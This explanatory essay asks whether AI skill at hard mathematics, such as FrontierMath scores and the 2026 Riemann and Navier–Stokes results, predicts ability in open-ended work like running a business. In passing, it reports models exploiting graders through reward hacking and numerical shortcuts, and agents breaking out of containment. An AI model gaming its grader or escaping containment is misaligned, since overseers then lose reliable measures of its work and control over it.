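# Whether AI systems' ability to solve hard mathematical problems predicts their competence in open-ended domains

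## Hard mathematics, open-ended work and what it means for one to predict the other

Mathematics is one of the main tests researchers use to compare frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. *AI in math*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the usual reasons: a program can check the answers, and the hardest problems reach the edge of human knowledge. Much of the work that people would like to give AI cannot be checked this way, because no program can mark a legal strategy, a research plan or an argument in ethics as correct. Whether success in mathematics is evidence of competence in such work became a pressing question in 2026, because AI had improved at mathematics much faster than most people had expected.

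On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, this function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and mathematicians extend it to the complex numbers. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers, and according to the hypothesis every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of the zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recalls that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, had given a 10% chance that another of the famous Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end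 of the year.

Scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) rose just as steeply. Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, began with 50 problems, most of them written by professors and postdocs who each condensed some weeks of research into one question. When it launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 38% for a later OpenAI model. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% and solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

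The first and last of those scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the problems and removed 7 in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. These changes explain little of the rise. Even if all 19 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect solver could have scored about 60% on the original set, and the best model scored 5%.

Starting a business is a very different task from working on the Riemann hypothesis. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that the testing company Andon Labs began at the end of November 2026 for its *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Three frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, started five real businesses each, and after 77 hours all 15 had lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first without making a sale. Few human founders would turn a profit in three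 days either, so the result is weak evidence of poor business sense. Williams raises the possibility that models could solve the toughest problems in mathematics and yet struggle to plan a wedding.

### How developers train a frontier model

Training starts with text prediction. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After training on trillions of tokens, the model has a great deal of knowledge, including mathematics, but no particular tendency to answer questions well.

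Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supplies some of that tendency by training the model to imitate example answers that developers collect. The method works only as far as someone can produce good examples.

Recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one, so developers train a reward model on human judgements. People pick the better answer in each of many pairs, and the reward model learns to give answers scores that fit those choices. In the usual formula, if answers A and B have scores a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Developers then train the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the score is only an estimate of human preference, the main model can learn to produce answers that score well without being good.

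Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the estimate with a check by a verifier, a program or rule that decides whether a result is correct. If the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and the verifier accepts three, training makes those three more likely and the other 13 less likely, then repeats the process on the next problem. Nobody has to show the model how to reach the solution. But some attempts must succeed, because if all 16 fail, they get the same score and the algorithm has no basis for favoring any of them. The task must also be verifiable, meaning that a program or rule can score the result reliably and with little computation.

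### How a program checks mathematics

A numerical answer is the simple case. For FrontierMath, the model submits a short piece of Python code that returns the answer, and gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) explains that a script compares the submission with the known solution. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a guess has less than a 1% chance of success. The script doesn't check the reasoning, so a model can earn the point through a numerical shortcut that no mathematician would accept as an argument. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last unsolved problem in Tier 4, said that AI models had looked for such shortcuts in earlier attempts, but henry reports that GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own.

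Alpöge's proof was in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Every Lean proof has to pass the kernel, a small program that tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results under a fixed set of rules. The kernel could contain a bug, so Lean's developers recommend also exporting a proof and running it through several independent checkers (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

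The Riemann proof runs to about 17 million lines, and no human has read them all (Pagel, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, 2026). Mathematicians could still be sure of it within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers in different programming languages accepted it (Lean community blog, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks and found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

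A proof checker cannot establish that a formal statement means what mathematicians take it to mean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone who writes "natural numbers" in Lean instead of "positive whole numbers" has written something false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The faulty statement compiles, though no proof of it will. This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had already vetted the statement in Lean's shared library, but it is larger elsewhere. Of some 290 theorems that came with Lean code in a mass release by OpenAI in October 2026, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main result. So a little human judgement is still needed even here,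 in deciding what to prove and how to write it down.

### What "open-ended" means

In the strict sense, a task is open-ended if no agreed rule determines which of two results is better, so scoring it takes judgement. Economists and philosophers would say that such a task lacks a clear utility function, a rule that ranks possible outcomes by giving each one a number. A proof has a simple utility function, which gives 1 if the checker accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. Nobody can write a utility function for essays on free will that other readers of such essays would accept.

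Experts can agree substantially without agreeing completely, though. One benchmark asks models to rate arguments and compares their ratings with those of human experts, who follow a written list of criteria. Epoch AI reports that the benchmark's creators had four to six people rate about 50 of the arguments independently, and from this estimated that the best achievable correlation with the experts' average was around 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

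People also call a task open-ended for reasons other than disagreement about how to score it. Feedback may be slow, there may be few chances to retry, or the available material may lack facts one needs. The goal may also be unstated, which is easy to confuse with having no agreed score. A couple planning a wedding may know exactly what they want but not have told the planner, whereas two philosophers may state their standards in full and still disagree about which essay is better.

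These properties often occur together, but they do come apart:

| | Proof of a given theorem | Forecast of an election | Strategy for a business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed score | Yes | Yes | In part: profit, but over what period and at what risk? |
| Feedback | Minutes to a day or so | Weeks or months | Months or years |
| Chances to retry | Almost unlimited | One per election | Few, and each costs money |
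| Context | Complete: axioms, definitions, earlier theorems | Incomplete: private polls, events still to come | Incomplete: customers, rivals, staff |
| Goal | Explicit | Explicit | Often unstated in part |

The election forecast is a middle case. It can be scored without judgement, for instance by squaring the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. A forecaster who gave the winner 70% gets 0.09, and one who gave the winner 90% gets 0.01, where lower is better. Yet the 70% forecast may have been the wiser one, and a single election cannot show whether it was. A model could practise on past elections, but it has probably read the results in its training text. A task can therefore have a clear utility function and still be poorly suited to learning by trial and error.

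Running a business combines several difficulties. In the spring of 2026 Andon Labs put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm, with instructions to make it profitable, to be friendly and easygoing, and to work out the details itself. The instructions left open how much profit to give up for friendliness. The agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, quotes the company's explanation that past orders had dropped out of the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. If that is right, the glove order was a failure of memory and has little to do with whether people can agree on what makes a good café.

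The 77-hour contest between the 15 businesses is also an awkward case. Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, a clear measure, so strictly speaking the contest was not open-ended. A missing score therefore cannot explain whatever went wrong. Longer memory might help an agent that forgets its orders, and more time might help one that has just opened a shop, but neither would settle a question on which experts disagree.

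### Three meanings of "predicts"

"Mathematics predicts competence elsewhere" can be a claim about models, about time or about training.

Across models, the claim is that today's models that are better at mathematics are also better at other things. A small counterexample comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of model ability that Epoch AI fits to scores on dozens of benchmarks, with separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Barry and Lee (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, report that GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Someone who chose between the two for programming based on their mathematics scores would have picked the slightly weaker model. However, one pair of models out of order is compatible with a strong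 overall correlation, and software engineering is itself a fairly verifiable field.

Across time, the claim is that progress in mathematics predicts progress elsewhere, perhaps after a lag. Forecasters care about this version, but it is hard to test because nearly every measure of AI ability has been rising. Conceptual reasoning is one example. It means reasoning by argument on questions that neither experiment nor proof can practically settle. Anthropic found that scores on an index of it had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with the best model at 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of about 91. FrontierMath Tier 4 scores rose over much of the same period, but that alone does not establish a link between the two. Better evidence would be repeated jumps in mathematics, each followed by a jump in the other field after a similar interval.

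The choice of benchmark also matters, because a saturated benchmark cannot show further progress, while scores on a harder one may have barely risen. In September 2026, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Burnham, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 open problems that a model must prove or disprove in Lean. GPT-6 Astra, which had a nearly perfect score on Tier 4, solved two of them.

Applied to training, the claim is that making a model better at mathematics causes it to get better at other work, an effect called transfer. To test this, a researcher trains one copy of a model on mathematics, leaves a second copy alone, and compares the two on open-ended tasks. A developer deciding what to train on needs this answer and cannot substitute either of the other two.

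AI models that are better at mathematics could also be better at other work without any transfer from one to the other. Across a whole school, children with bigger feet know more words because both increase with age, and within a single class the link mostly disappears. Money and computing power could play the role of age for AI models, since a company with more of both can train its models on more mathematics and more of everything else. Progress in other fields could also follow progress in mathematics without transfer, if developers worked out a training method on mathematics and adapted it to other fields a year later. Conversely, transfer could be real even if the models that were better at mathematics were worse at other work. A company that spent its whole training budget on mathematics might get some benefit in business tasks and still lose to a rival that had trained on business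 tasks directly.

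## The case that hard mathematics measures a general ability

Hard mathematics may draw on abilities that all demanding work needs, which is one reason to expect success in it to carry over to other domains. Settling a research problem and planning a company's strategy both require reasoning coherently for a long time, dropping ideas that don't work and noticing one's own mistakes. Researchers at OpenAI have made this case in public several times, though they have a commercial interest in its being true.

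### Long reasoning with no room for error

Sébastien Bubeck and Ernest Ryu, former academic mathematics researchers who now work at OpenAI, set out the argument in *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, an April 2026 episode of the company's podcast. Bubeck starts by observing that one mistake invalidates a whole proof, however good the rest of it is.

Suppose a model gets each step of a proof right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. It will complete 100 steps without an error 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. If it also finds and repairs 99 of every 100 errors, it will complete the 1,000 steps correctly about 90% of the time. So a model that regularly produces long correct proofs is either extremely accurate or good at catching its own mistakes. Bubeck hopes models will keep this habit of self-correction when they work on other things.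 He adds that schools teach mathematics for the same reason, to train logical thinking.

Ryu's own example only partly supports the argument. After more than 40 hours of failed attempts without AI, he solved a 42-year-old question about a well-known optimization algorithm by working with ChatGPT for 12 hours over three days. But he did much of the error-correction himself, stepping in whenever the model went wrong and steering it towards approaches that seemed new.

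A result from the following month doesn't have this weakness. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane can grow only barely faster than n. *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how a model refuted this on its own, with arrangements that have at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ above zero. The model took its main tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. OpenAI says that it was a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics, and that the abilities it showed would also be useful in biology, physics, materials science, engineering and medicine. In all of these fields an experiment, a trial or a working machine can eventually show who was right, so the list doesn't include work that is open-ended in the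 strict sense. OpenAI also leaves it to people to choose the problems and interpret the results.

### General methods and general ability

Bubeck also argues that OpenAI's training techniques are not specific to mathematics. He thinks progress shows up first in mathematics partly because it is easy to measure there, and he expects the same progress in all the sciences.

An experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, which was enough for a gold medal. Alexander Wei, who led the work, said in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) that the team had chosen general-purpose methods "in the hope that they'll also apply to domains beyond math".

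Olympiad answers are proofs in ordinary language, several pages long, so a program cannot grade them by comparing them with a known number. Wei's announcement, reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, presents the result as a step beyond training on clear-cut, verifiable rewards. If that is right, OpenAI had begun to solve the problem that makes open-ended work hard to train for. But the proofs were still much easier to grade than open-ended work. According to *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Sequoia Capital's interview with the team, three former medallists graded each proof and agreed every time, which three philosophers grading essays on free will would be unlikely to do.

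The same interviewer asked whether being great at competition mathematics makes a model great at everything else. Wei replied that the team had set out to improve reinforcement learning in general and looked forward to using the improvements in other domains. His colleague Noam Brown added that this would take some time. Neither claimed that the Olympiad model was already better at other work.

A method can be general without producing a general ability. Flashcards work for both French and anatomy, but using them to learn French doesn't teach a student anatomy. If OpenAI's methods are general, their success in mathematics is a reason to expect success in other domains once developers apply them there. It is much weaker evidence of how well today's best mathematical model can run a business.

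### The argument from difficulty

The second line of argument concerns what the task requires, regardless of training method. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an August 2026 essay from the AI company Goodfire, argues that proving the Riemann hypothesis probably requires being good at mathematics, which is difficult without being at least somewhat good at thinking in general.

The argument has force because nobody knows an easy way to solve hard mathematical problems. Unlike an exam question, a major conjecture has no known solution and no guarantee that one can be found in the time available. Anyone working on it has to plan over a long period, invent abstractions that make the problem manageable, and recognise dead ends before spending months on them. A system that succeeds has presumably done all this, or something that serves the same purpose.

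Daniel Litt, a mathematician, made a similar connection in July 2025, before AI had done any of this. In a comment quoted by Willison (2025), Litt guessed that the obstacles to AI doing high-quality research mathematics were long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He thought many of the same obstacles kept AI from doing many jobs. If so, the theorems of 2026 suggest that developers have overcome some of them, but not necessarily all, since a proof checker makes rewards clear in mathematics but not in business.

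One objection is that a computer might replace insight with brute search, as chess programs did. We can examine this using figures from the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about whether the equations for a smoothly moving fluid can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that they can. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. In about 88 hours, they sent one another 2.7 million messages and produced roughly 130 billion tokens.

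This search, though enormous by human standards, is tiny compared with what blind search would need. If a proof involved just 100 decisions with ten options each, there would be 10^100 combinations, while 130 billion is about 10^11. The agents must have had some sense of which directions were promising.

Still, a group of 10,000 agents can succeed even if most of them choose poorly, as long as one chooses well and the group can recognise the good choice, which is easier in mathematics than almost anywhere else. People also made some of the important choices. OpenAI's researchers moved agents to Navier–Stokes after a smaller group had solved a related problem, and they passed the most useful ideas from group to group. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) points out in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that the work also built on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis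 Martínez-Zoroa.

The Goodfire essay argues that training on almost anything should produce general ability, because general skill helps with so many tasks that even a badly designed exercise tends to reward it. The essay adds that capable systems then repair their own defects. For example, a model might wrongly learn that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with a 2. When it uses such an answer to simulate a bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong, and the model can trace the error and stop trusting the habit.

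In this example, the failed simulation exposes the error. The essay itself relies on this point to argue that bad values, unlike bad arithmetic, do not correct themselves, because no fact about the world contradicts them. Standards for judging an essay seem to fall between these two. A model could detect a contradiction in its own argument, but a preference for glib arguments might never cause a failure it could detect. So the mechanism should work well for engineering but least well for the work that is hardest to score.

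### Whether sceptics are moving the test

Aaronson himself argues that people should be honest in updating their beliefs. He recalls that twenty years ago, sceptical computer scientists called an AI takeover implausible because there would be plenty of warning first. They said the time to panic would be when such warnings came, for instance when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved major mathematical problems, even Millennium Prize Problems. Both things had happened by September 2026, and he objects to the "neverending shell game" in which people deny that they ever doubted the latest achievement and name a new one that would really impress them. He suggests asking what one would have concluded if the news had arrived 20 years earlier.

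Suppose a sceptic in 2006 thought that a generally capable AI would have a 90% chance of solving a Millennium problem and a narrow AI would have a 5% chance. Seeing an AI solve one should then multiply the sceptic's odds that it is generally capable by 18. If the sceptic now decides that a narrow AI had a 50% chance all along, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.8. Revising the estimate is cheating if the only reason for doing so is that the result came in.

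A sceptic can fairly revise the 5% after learning something about how the result came about. For example, the sceptic may not have foreseen in 2006 that models could practise on vast numbers of problems with a program marking every attempt. We can tell whether a revised test is fair or an evasion by asking why it was revised.

The prediction that Aaronson holds people to was also about whether AI would transform the world, not whether one model would be good at both mathematics and business. Aaronson thinks the transformation has begun but is "wildly unevenly distributed". One can accept everything in his post and still expect AI to be much better at some kinds of intellectual work than at others.

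### What human test scores show

Inferring general ability from mathematics seems natural partly because of our experience with people. Most of us would expect someone who had proved the Riemann hypothesis to be quick at other intellectual work, and there is good evidence for this expectation. As Ilić and Gignac summarise in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, people's scores on different mental tests have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50, and a general factor, a single underlying quantity, accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance.

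A simple model connects the two figures. Measure every score in standard deviations from the average, and write it as

score = λg + s,

where g is the general factor, s is whatever is specific to that test, and λ is how strongly the test depends on g. Let g also have a standard deviation of 1, and let s be unrelated to g and to the specific parts of other tests. If λ is 0.7 for two tests, then g accounts for λ² = 49% of the variance in each, and the correlation between them is also 0.49. Someone two standard deviations above average in mathematics, in roughly the top 2%, would on average be about one standard deviation above average on the other test, in the top 16%. That is a real advantage, but with plenty of exceptions.

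Psychologists have tested many times whether practising one skill improves others. They call it near transfer when practice helps with a closely related skill, as when algebra helps with geometry, and far transfer when it helps with a distant one, as if algebra helped with Chinese. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, describe an analysis that combined 14 earlier meta-analyses, with 21,968 participants, covering memory training, video games, music, chess and exercise games. The analysis found near transfer. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th to about the 55th percentile. It fell to 0.00 when the analysis corrected for unpublished results and kept only studies with an active control group, meaning one that also did some new activity.

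The type of control group matters because people who start something new may improve through excitement or expectation. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports that music lessons appear to raise children's cognitive and academic results by 0.25 standard deviations compared with children who did nothing special, but by only 0.03 compared with children who did another activity.

Chess shows how misleading a correlation can be. Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on cognitive ability. Yet Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues (2018) found no effect of chess teaching on mathematics, reading or science scores in a randomised trial with more than 4,000 English children. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Chess in Primary Schools* reports that the children taught chess had 30 hours of lessons with an experienced player, typically in place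 of subjects such as music or PE, and took the tests a year after the lessons ended.

Mathematics itself does slightly better, which gives some support to Bubeck's comparison with schools. Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, followed students who had chosen either mathematics or English literature after compulsory schooling. The mathematics students' reasoning about "if P then Q" changed more, though no one had taught them conditional logic. But it moved towards a reading that logicians consider defective. Across this line of research, according to *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?*, mathematics students got better at rejecting two invalid inferences, from "Q" to "P" and from "not P" to "not Q". The English mathematics students also became less willing to accept a valid one,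 from "not Q" to "not P". So studying mathematics seems to change how people reason, but the change is narrow and not always an improvement.

### How scores can correlate without transfer

The formula explains how strong correlations can coexist with weak transfer. Differences in g between people raise or lower all their scores together, which produces the correlation. Practice mostly raises s for the skill practised. A mathematics test can't distinguish someone who is naturally two standard deviations above average, and will probably do well elsewhere, from someone who gained those two standard deviations through coaching and should do no better elsewhere than before.

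Developers train models heavily on mathematics, partly because the answers are easy to check. In human terms, a frontier model could therefore resemble the coached student, with a lower g than any person with the same score. Ilić and Gignac leave open the related question of whether high scores in the language models they studied reflect something like intelligence or just acquired expertise.

Studies in which chess lessons failed to improve people's other skills are also weak evidence about transfer in AI models. Thirty hours of chess make small changes to a brain that evolution and years of childhood have already shaped. A model starts with random parameters, so any general ability it has comes from training. It also uses the same parameters for every task, so training on mathematics changes the ones it uses to write essays, for better or worse. We therefore have to test the models themselves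 to learn whether mathematical ability correlates with other abilities and whether training on mathematics improves them.

### What a lasting gap would mean

A gap between mathematics and open-ended work in 2026 doesn't refute Bubeck's argument. He could say that developers have only begun to apply the general methods elsewhere, or that a model that forgets its shop's past orders needs a better memory before anyone can judge its business sense. Both replies imply that the gap should shrink.

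Suppose developers spent several generations of models applying the methods used for mathematics to open-ended work, with enough memory and suitable tools, and progress there still lagged far behind mathematics. People who think hard mathematics measures a general ability would then have to concede that long, error-free reasoning was not the main thing models lacked for open-ended work. They would also have to accept that the methods were less general than they looked, and worked best where graders agree on what counts as success.

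They could instead make the weaker claim that such reasoning is necessary but not sufficient for demanding work. This is quite plausible, and it would still let us predict failure, since a model that can't hold a long argument together will probably make a poor researcher. But a high score in mathematics would no longer be enough to predict success.

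## The case that mathematics is special because answers can be checked

AI models may have become so good at mathematics mainly because a computer can check their work. If so, the theorems of 2026 show how far today's training methods can go when checking is easy and reliable, but they are much weaker evidence about work that nobody can check this way.

### How checking drives progress

In RLVR, a model attempts problems, a verifier checks the answers, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. Developers repeat this loop with harder and harder problems. We can see how much the loop depends on the verifier by trying to run it on a task that lacks one, such as writing a plan to rescue a failing café.

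A model can easily write a thousand different proofs or plans from the same prompt, because it generates each token partly at random.

Checking attempts is much harder for the café. As an invented example, suppose training takes ten million graded attempts. If a program grades each attempt in one second on a processor that costs five cents an hour, all the grading costs about $140. If an expert charges $50 per grade, it costs $500 million. And if the only real test of a plan is to run the café for a year, developers cannot get the grades at any price, because the model has to learn from one batch of attempts before it makes the next. Even with 10,000 cafés open at once, 1,000 batches would take 1,000 years.

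Developers can use a cheaper grader, such as a reward model, but when the grader makes mistakes, training reinforces bad attempts. Suppose 1% of the model's attempts are good, and the grader accepts all of them and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 good ones and 495 bad ones, so about five out of every six attempts that training reinforces are bad. Reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the grader's mistakes, makes this worse.

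Even a perfect verifier provides very little information per attempt. It gives one verdict, pass or fail, on reasoning that may run to thousands of tokens, and doesn't identify the step that went wrong. Understanding AI reports that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person who gets a problem wrong can often find the mistake and learn from it directly. Models need far more attempts, so the resources required to check each one matter a great deal.

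The problems also have to be neither too hard nor too easy, so that some attempts pass and others fail. If each attempt passes with probability p, the chance that 16 attempts include both passes and failures is

1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶.

In some forms of reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same problem several times and learns from it only if some attempts are right and others are wrong. If the model makes 16 independent attempts, each with probability p of being right, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is 97% when p is 0.2, but only 15% when p is 0.01 or 0.99. Developers therefore need to keep finding harder problems as the model improves. For an open-ended task such as advising a café owner, they can easily make up harder situations, but without grades they can't tell when the model has mastered the easier ones.

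The verifier is also useful after training. A model that proves a theorem on 1% of its attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300, and the proof checker will identify the attempt that worked. The owner of the café would have 300 plans and no reliable way to choose between them. Failed proofs do no harm to a theorem, but the owner couldn't safely test the plans one by one because the café might not survive two bad ones.

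### From what people can specify to what they can verify

*Verifiability* (2025) turns this mechanism into a general rule about automation. Karpathy argues that in the 1980s, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether someone could specify the work as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. Today developers specify an objective instead, and an algorithm searches for a neural network that meets it. The best predictor is now whether a task is verifiable, because that determines how much a model can practise.

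Karpathy sets three conditions for practice. The environment must be resettable, so the model can start again; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so an automated process can score each one. Proving theorems meets all three. Running a café fails the first two and meets the third only in part, since profit is measurable but takes a long time to come in. For such tasks, developers must rely on imitation, which Karpathy considers weaker, or hope that skills generalise from other training. He thinks this is why AI has progressed more slowly in creative and strategic work than in mathematics and code.

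One of his examples of a verifiable task is getting people to spend time watching videos. Software can measure watch time precisely, but people can watch for hours without thinking the videos are good. So a task can be verifiable by one measure while what people care about remains a matter of judgement.

Software is a useful comparison because a program can check some qualities of a piece of code but not others. In an April 2026 talk, published with *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy said that AI agents had become so reliable by December 2025 that he couldn't remember when he had last corrected them. Yet he still found much of their code bloated, repetitive and brittle, and models could not simplify a small program of his however often he asked. He guesses that training rewards code that works but doesn't adequately reward elegance. The difference fits his theory well, since a lack of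 programming knowledge can hardly explain it, though the evidence is one programmer's impression.

In the same talk, Karpathy qualified his rule by saying that models are best at verifiable tasks that AI companies also care about. He added that people can make almost anything verifiable to some extent, for instance by having a panel of models judge a piece of writing. If he is right, the gap between mathematics and open-ended work depends partly on how hard companies have tried to close it.

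### Hilton's forecast

Jacob Hilton, a former set theorist who works on AI alignment theory at the research organisation ARC, based a prediction on the same idea. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (2025), he wrote that AI might be "vastly superhuman" at mathematics for several years in the late 2020s and early 2030s while still doing worse than people at most white-collar jobs.

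Hilton used "vastly superhuman" to mean roughly that someone could give the AI a mathematical problem and get back a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours, if a human mathematician could have found an informal version in about ten years. He thought this was a serious possibility within four to eight years, even if AI did nothing to speed up AI research.

His main reason was historical. Researchers had needed relatively little effort to build superhuman AI where scoring was easy and automatic, as in board games and video games. Mathematics seemed to be following the same pattern, since AI had gone from struggling with primary-school problems to winning an Olympiad gold medal in four years.

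Hilton argued that to surpass humans, a model would need a way to generate new problems rather than rely on a fixed set that people have already solved. The problems would have to be varied enough to cover the mathematics people care about and increase in difficulty gradually enough for the model to learn from them. The model would also need to translate reliably between ordinary mathematical language and a formal language such as Lean. Ordinary language keeps the problems interesting to mathematicians, and formal language makes the checking hard to cheat. Hilton thought both problem generation and translation were within reach.

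He expected other work to move more slowly because good feedback on it is expensive. He thought companies would eventually pay for that feedback where the work was valuable enough, but building the infrastructure might take years. He therefore found a lag of two to five years or more quite plausible.

Hilton also extrapolated AI companies' revenue. If it grew tenfold in four years, as OpenAI was projecting for itself, and tenfold again in the next four, it would reach only about 1% of world GDP by 2033. This argument has little to do with whether answers can be checked. Businesses might be slow to adopt AI even if it could do the work well, so slow automation would not by itself show that models were bad at tasks without a verifier.

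Hilton did think that training on verifiable tasks had already helped with some tasks that are hard to verify, and that mathematical reasoning might be improving other abilities in current models. But he expected the benefit to shrink as models moved beyond human level, because further progress would increasingly depend on intuitions specific to particular areas of mathematics. Getting better at the cohomology of moduli spaces, for example, helps with far fewer other tasks than getting better at arithmetic.

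### Whether models can do the checking themselves

Several people who replied to Hilton accepted most of the forecast but questioned how far the advantages of mathematics would be confined to it. One doubted that formal proof was the key and guessed that the 2025 Olympiad results came from models that had learned to check informal proofs, written in ordinary language. The commenter pointed out that human mathematicians have mostly relied on informal checking too. If models could check informal proofs robustly, the same skill might carry over to other work that is fairly easy to check, including much of software engineering and AI research.

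Hilton agreed that formal proof had probably not driven the Olympiad results. But he suspected that training still depended on known answers or reference solutions, which don't exist for problems that nobody has solved. He also expected progress on easily checked software tasks to keep pace with progress in mathematics, but thought most tasks in the economy were vaguer.

Evidence from 2026 mostly favours Hilton on the reliability of informal checking. Nature reported that language models could be useful for checking mathematical text but missed many errors and reported others that weren't there. Researchers told the journal that translating a proof into Lean was safer. Many of the year's best-known results came with Lean proofs, but this doesn't show how developers trained the models that found them. A company can train a model with an informal grader and use Lean only at the end to convince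 others.

The same commenter also objected that Hilton's forecast sets aside the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, and said the forecast might depend heavily on that assumption. Fully automating research engineering, the job of building and running AI experiments, might make AI progress three times as fast, and much of that engineering is easy to check. So a model could be poor at open-ended work and still help to build a successor that is good at it. The commenter nevertheless agreed that the forecast was plausible.

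Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, made a similar point after the Riemann proof. He wrote that the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He accepts that being able to check answers is what matters, but thinks enough tasks can be checked for AI to be dangerous.

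Another reply went further and argued that a superhuman mathematician would almost by definition be a superhuman programmer. The argument relies on the Curry–Howard correspondence, a precise link between proofs and programs. For example, one can extract a program that sorts lists from a suitable proof that every list of numbers has a sorted version. But someone first has to write down exactly what the program should do, which is simple for sorting and very hard for an app that people will enjoy using.

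People can also change their work to suit AI. One commenter suggested that if posing a problem formally became almost the same as solving it, whole industries might start stating their problems that way. An engineering firm that now builds and tests prototypes, because that is cheaper than paying a mathematician for ten years, could go through dozens of designs a day on paper. Hilton agreed that the economy would adapt, but thought this might take longer than it would take AI to catch up on the original tasks.

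### The forecast in late 2026

The mathematical half of Hilton's forecast has held up well. About a year after making it, Hilton wrote in *The future of human mathematics* that he had, if anything, underestimated the pace and expected superhuman theorem proving before the end of the decade. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and then joined OpenAI's safety team, went further. He said in *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* (Understanding AI, 2026) that AI would "very shortly" be robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do.

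Still, AI had not clearly met Hilton's definition by the end of November. The Riemann hypothesis is presumably harder than anything the definition requires, since mathematicians had failed to prove it for more than 160 years. But Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, emphasises that the proof took months and extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician, whereas Hilton had in mind a couple of hours without guidance.

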